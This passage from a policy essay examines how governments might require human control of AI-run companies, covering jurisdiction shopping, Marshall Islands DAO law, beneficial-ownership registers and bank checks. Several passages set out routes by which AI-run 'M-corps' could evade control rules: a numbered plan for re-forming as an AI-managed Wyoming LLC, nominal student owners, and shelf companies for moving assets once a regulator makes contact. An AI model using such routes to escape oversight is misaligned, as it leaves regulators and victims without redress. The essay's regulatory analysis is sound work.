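| Online shop that takes cards | Easy, through the owner's account | Needs a false identity or a helper's account |
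| Heater importer | Possible, but one fire could ruin the owner | Very difficult: suppliers and insurers want a named party |
| Café or shop with a lease | Possible, if the owner signs | Only through a helper who is the tenant in law |
| Solar farm with outside investors | Impractical, because investors want limited liability | Practically impossible |
| Fraud or illegal services | Possible, but the owner risks prison | Possible, and victims may have nobody to sue |

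The case in the middle column matters more for the next few years because it needs no new technology and hardly any deception. It is limited mainly by the owner's willingness to risk personal liability. Insurance could partly replace limited liability. For example, a heater importer with $3 million of cover could survive the $2 million fire. The insurer would then have its own reason to ask who, if anyone, checks the AI's decisions, and could charge more if no one does. Owners with no assets to lose would skip the insurance, leaving their victims no better off than if they had dealt with an LLC that had no assets.

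For a large business, though, avoiding incorporation is a far worse option than hiring a front man. Byrnes's Everything, Inc. could not hold its land and patents safely without a legal person to own them, and a human who owned them personally would be risking a fortune on every decision the AI made.

The right-hand column is mostly a problem for the police. An AI that nobody owns would struggle to sell heaters honestly, because honest trade depends on enforceable contracts. Fraud and extortion don't, so having no legal existence would be a much smaller handicap to an ownerless AI that turned to crime. LoPucki made a similar prediction about companies run by software. Rules about directors and partners would be irrelevant to an ownerless criminal AI, and the authorities would have to rely on hosts to switch it off, exchanges to freeze its money and developers to make models that refuse criminal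 work.

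## Whether lenient jurisdictions undo a strict rule

A business that forms its company elsewhere keeps the advantages that an unregistered business loses. If Ohio required a human in control of every company it registers, a heater importer could form an LLC in a more permissive state and keep selling from the same warehouse, still with limited liability. LoPucki thinks such moves, together with competition between governments for registrations, make it virtually impossible for any government to regulate AI control of companies. That is probably right for rules that cover only the companies a government creates, but a rule that covers every company trading in its territory is much harder to escape.

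### How a company formed in one state trades in another

The internal affairs doctrine, on which Bayern relies, leaves matters such as how the owners elect directors, what the directors owe them and who may manage an LLC to the law of the place of formation. Ohio law still governs most of what the company does in Ohio, including its taxes, its treatment of staff and the safety of its heaters. The importer could use this division as follows:

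1. The owner forms an LLC in Wyoming with an operating agreement that leaves every decision to an AI.
2. The LLC registers in Ohio as a "foreign" company, a term that in US law covers other states as well as other countries. It gives its name, its home state and an agent in Ohio who will accept legal papers.
3. The old Ohio company sells its stock and transfers its lease to the new one, then dissolves.
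4. The new company sells heaters to the same customers. If one burns down a house, Ohio law decides whether the company is liable, but Wyoming law decides whether an AI may run it and, normally, whether the owner must pay its debts.

Many LLC statutes forbid officials to refuse the registration in step 2 just because the other state's company law differs. A legislature can change that, and California has tried something similar. Its code applies some Californian rules, including those on electing directors, to certain corporations formed elsewhere that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. A Californian appeal court upheld this provision in 1982, but in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a Delaware corporation. Courts might split the same way over a control requirement that applied to companies formed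 in other states, with Ohio's judges enforcing it and Wyoming's refusing to.

Ohio would do better to make human control a condition of selling in the state. The US Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade with other states, and a state generally can't make a company register if it only ships goods in from outside. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The case helps Ohio but doesn't settle the question, because a rule about who runs the seller goes further than a rule about how a product is made. Congress could impose the condition nationally without facing these limits.

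### Centros and the British companies that traded in Germany

In the European Union, one country's lenient company law has already defeated another's strict rule. A Danish couple formed a British company, Centros, with £100 of capital, because a Danish company needed 200,000 kroner. Centros never traded in Britain, and the Danish authorities refused to register a branch in Denmark. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice held that the refusal breached the freedom to set up business across the Union, even though the couple's purpose was to avoid the Danish rule.

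The Court extended this in two later cases. *Überseering* (2002) required Germany to let a Dutch company sue in its courts although the company had moved its management to Germany. *Inspire Art* (2003) stopped the Netherlands from imposing its own minimum capital on a British company that traded only there. Tens of thousands of German entrepreneurs registered British companies, which let them avoid Germany's €25,000 minimum. In 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only €1 of capital.

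The Court rejected the minimum capital rules, but it might accept a control requirement. It allows a member state to restrict foreign companies for a strong public reason, if the restriction treats everyone alike, achieves its purpose and goes no further than necessary. In *Centros* it thought creditors could protect themselves, partly because the company openly presented itself as a British one. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can't find out beforehand that its owner is a foreign company, so a government has a better argument for a rule that protects accident victims. The Union could avoid the dispute by legislating for all its members.

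Companies from outside the EU don't have the same freedom. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a German partnership, so its members lost their limited liability. Since Britain left the EU, German courts have applied the same reasoning to British companies. Refusing recognition is a serious threat to a rich owner, but not to a company with no human owner. It also depends on where the company is managed, which is hard to determine when the manager is software running on rented servers in three countries. And Germany has a treaty with the United States under which it recognises US companies, so a German court would find it harder to refuse recognition to an AI-run LLC from Wyoming than to one from the Marshall Islands.

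### What the Marshall Islands requires of humans

In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of AI-run companies, or M-corps, are registered in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or the EU. Markovic compares the scenario to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user operates many fake identities, except that the M-corps are real companies with the right to sue.

The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets a founder choose an "algorithmically managed" company, which is managed by a smart contract (a program on a blockchain). Members owe the company no fiduciary duties unless its documents provide for them. The registrar has to approve any application that complies with the Act, and must do so within 30 days.

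But the Act requires more human involvement than the scenario suggests. At formation and every year afterwards, the company must report each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address, passport number and cryptocurrency wallets linked to the company. If no member holds 25 per cent, it must report whoever has "actual, effective, or sufficient responsibility or control". Wilfully false reports are unlawful. The registrar may order a company dissolved if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

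That last provision is very close to the control requirement Hoel and Aguirre want. But the Act doesn't define control, and since it lets a program manage the company, control must mean something less than management. A member who could vote to dissolve the company might have enough control. The Act doesn't require the company to prove that its reported owner ever uses such a power, so the company could probably name anyone with a passport, such as a student.

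An AI planning the scenario would also risk detection, because the Act names a single firm, MIDAO Directory Services, as registered agent for every DAO company. That firm could notice if 5,000 applications arrived with the same passport number. But the Act doesn't limit how many companies one person may own, and the registrar would have to decide whether to act against 5,000 paying customers. A victim or foreign regulator might qualify as an "interested party", who can ask a court to dissolve a company, but the court must first find that further efforts would be futile.

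The Act even encourages something like the readable records that Hoel and Aguirre want. A DAO need not keep ordinary accounts and minutes if its decisions are on a public blockchain and if human-readable explanations remain available until five years after it dissolves.

The group could instead use ordinary Marshall Islands corporations. International Registries, which runs the country's registry for foreign businesses, advertises ready-made shelf companies in its *Corporate FAQs* and says that directors' and shareholders' names need not appear in any public register. A group that bought shelf companies in advance could move assets into them the day a regulator contacted it. However, the country's *Beneficial Ownership Regulations, 2023* require a beneficial owner to be a natural person, so two companies that owned each other would have trouble naming one.

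Other jurisdictions that welcome unusual companies also call for a named human in the company's documents. The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* provides for a "designated natural person", and Argentina's bill for non-human corporations would require a human representative. So far, an AI-run company that registered in one of these places would still need a front man or a human owner who doesn't interfere.

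### What companies move for

Delaware is the best place to test the fear that governments will compete by weakening their rules. More than 2.28 million entities have their legal home there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Founders formed 334,461 new entities in 2025, or more than 1,300 each working day, which is too many for officials to look closely at who controls each one when it registers.

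In early 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that summer. *DExit Trends* (2026), by the consultancy Analysis Group, compares the filings of large public companies before and after the ruling. It reports that Delaware gained four such companies through moves in 2022 and 2023, then lost a net 11 between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. Delaware's share of companies newly listing on the stock market fell from over 80 per cent to 75 per cent. In June 2026 Dell's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to move its legal home to Texas too (Chowdhury 2026, *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas*).

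In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which makes it easier for controlling shareholders to defend deals in which they have a personal interest and narrows other shareholders' access to company records. Texas and Nevada market themselves as places where directors face fewer shareholder lawsuits. Delaware's response supports part of LoPucki's argument, because the state changed its law within about a year of the first departures, even though a net loss of 11 large companies is tiny beside two million entities. The change also favoured the people who choose where a company registers, and they are mostly the same people a control requirement would burden.

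The evidence that companies are leaving Delaware in large numbers is much weaker. Delaware expected more than $2.1 billion from its registered businesses, about $100 million more than the year before, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez credited Senate Bill 21 and marketing with settling people's anxiety. Choose Delaware's *No DExit*, a promotional page, reports that founders formed about 30 per cent more Delaware corporations in 2025 than in 2024, while the national level stayed flat. Many companies evidently value Delaware's experienced judges and familiar law enough to stay, even when another state offers directors more protection.

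None of these moves let a company escape the law of the places where it trades. Tesla must still obey federal securities law and, at its Californian factory, Californian employment law. The record therefore shows that a state can easily lose registrations by being strict about internal affairs, but it is little evidence of whether firms would give up customers to avoid a condition on trading. The record also comes from companies run by humans. Dell needed a shareholder vote to leave, whereas an AI in charge of a company with one passive owner could prepare the move in an afternoon.

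### Conditions on trading

A government has the most leverage over businesses with property or customers in its territory. Congress could require every company that sells to Americans, wherever it was formed, to name a human controller who lives in the United States and to deposit $100,000 against future claims. A group of 5,000 AI-run companies would then have to deposit $500 million. If the group merged into 20 companies to save money, the deposits would fall to $2 million, but regulators would have only 20 to pursue and the group would have far fewer places to hide its assets.

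Residence matters because the police can't easily question a controller who lives in the Marshall Islands, but it doesn't guarantee that the person controls anything. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who ordinarily lives there, and service firms openly sell foreigners the services of a nominee director. The host country would still have to apply the tests of real control that it applies to its own companies.

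Rules that reach foreign firms can be hard to enforce against a company with little to lose locally. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, tens of millions of euros in total. Clearview had no office in the EU, disputed that the rules applied to it and left much of the money unpaid. The Dutch authority fined it a further €30.5 million in 2024 and announced that it would look into holding the company's managers personally liable, which would not be possible with an M-corp because it has no managers.

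A heater importer is much easier to pressure than Clearview, because customs officers can hold its goods and a court can seize its warehouse. But an AI-run manufacturer abroad could sell through an American wholesaler that humans really run, and a condition on the seller would not reach the manufacturer. To do that, the law would have to cover suppliers, as California's pork law in effect does. Checking compliance would then take far more work, since one heater may contain parts from 40 companies.

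### What banks must ask

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to stop companies from choosing a lenient country to avoid financial checks. Under its standards, governments should make banks identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, and should make sure investigators can find out who owns the companies formed in their territory. Around 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards. The FATF can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat business from those countries with more suspicion.

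That pressure works best on small countries whose companies depend on foreign banks. This may help explain why Findley and colleagues found sellers of companies in tax havens stricter than those in rich countries. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency of company ownership, but the country remained a centre of world finance.

M-corps could exploit a gap in the present standards that Knobel describes, which lets a bank record the senior manager when it finds no human owner or controller. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want the standards updated. The simplest change would be to tell banks to refuse a company if software runs it and the only human they can find is the manager on paper. But banks would need more than a passport to establish who really controls the company.

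FATF members decide by consensus, so a new standard would need American support. Washington has recently been moving the other way.

### The US register of company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to give investigators a federal database of company owners. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) raised its rating of the United States in 2024. After court injunctions, the Treasury suspended enforcement against US citizens and domestic companies in early March 2025. On 26 March its financial crime bureau, FinCEN, exempted every company formed in the United States, so the rule now covered only about 20,000 foreign companies.

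In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. They argue that the Treasury has rewritten the statute by exempting 99.9 per cent of the businesses it covered, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The exemption remains in force while the case continues, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

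Delaware and Nevada are among the plaintiffs, although both earn money from company registrations. Their attorneys general, not the officials who run the registries, decided to join the suit, but the decision is consistent with the states' financial interests. A state that alone requires companies to name their owners may lose registrations to its neighbours. A federal requirement doesn't create that risk, because a company can't avoid it by choosing another state. Governments that compete over their own rules may therefore still welcome a rule that binds all of them.

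The cutback makes the United States one of the more lenient jurisdictions for hiding who owns a company. A Marshall Islands DAO must give its registrar a passport number every year, whereas an ordinary Wyoming LLC no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it. Even a foreign company registered to trade in a US state reports only its non-American owners. If an American student owned a Marshall Islands company that sold heaters in Ohio, the company would have no owner to report.

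State registries do little to fill this gap. *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes Cyndy Jackson, a registered agent for more than 350 companies. Her state doesn't require agents to be trained or to check the companies' owners, and she relies on the internet and her instincts instead. "You just have to kind of go on trust," she said.

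US banks still have to collect ownership details when a company opens an account, and FinCEN has reaffirmed that this is an important control. But Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN must revise the banks' rule to reflect the narrower reporting duty, and nobody yet knows how much of it will remain. For now, investigators who want to know who owns a domestic company will often have to find out which bank it uses and ask that bank.

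### What one large market could enforce alone

Whether a firm complies or leaves depends largely on the size of the market. Suppose real human control costs a heater company $400,000 a year, and the company earns $100,000 a year in Estonia and $30 million in the United States. It would probably leave Estonia, but it would hire the people required to keep its American customers.

The United States has already used its market to change how foreign banks behave. A 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, set a 30 per cent deduction from certain American payments to foreign banks that did not report accounts held by Americans. More than 100 jurisdictions made agreements with Washington to implement it. The law worked because few banks could do without access to American finance. An equally determined government could tell foreign banks to identify the human in control of any company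 that pays or receives dollars.

| Rule | Could the US or EU enforce it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human control as a condition of selling there | Yes, against firms with assets or many customers there | Front men, and sales through wholesalers |
| No limited liability for foreign AI-run companies | Yes, though treaties may restrict it | No effect without a human owner to sue |
| Controller checks on bank customers | Largely, through access to dollars or euros | Cryptocurrency |
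| Identifying owners through a chain of foreign companies | Only partly | Needs foreign registries to collect and share names |
| Seizing assets held abroad | Rarely | Needs foreign courts |
| Stopping other countries from forming AI-run companies | No | Needs agreement, or heavy pressure |

A US state would be less able to enforce a strict rule than the table suggests for the whole country, because it can't control the banking system and its residents can register companies in other states. California could probably set conditions that firms would accept, but firms might stop selling in Idaho if it did the same. An EU member acting alone has a similar problem, because under *Centros* it must generally accept companies formed in other member states.

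Agreement between governments matters most for catching companies that have already moved their money. If an M-corp defrauds customers in Ohio and sends the proceeds through companies in four countries, investigators may need help from all four, and one refusal could keep them from tracing the money. The agreement wouldn't have to include every country at first. If the United States and the EU both cut off companies registered in places that refused to help, a registry that depended on foreign business would have good reason to cooperate.

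Agreement would also matter if AI-run companies became much cheaper to run than those with humans in charge. A condition on trading protects an American heater maker at home, because its foreign rivals must meet it too. It doesn't help the American firm in Brazil, where it would still have to pay for human managers and an AI-run competitor might not. Exporters would press Congress to relax the rule for them, and the only good answer would be to persuade Brazil to adopt it too.
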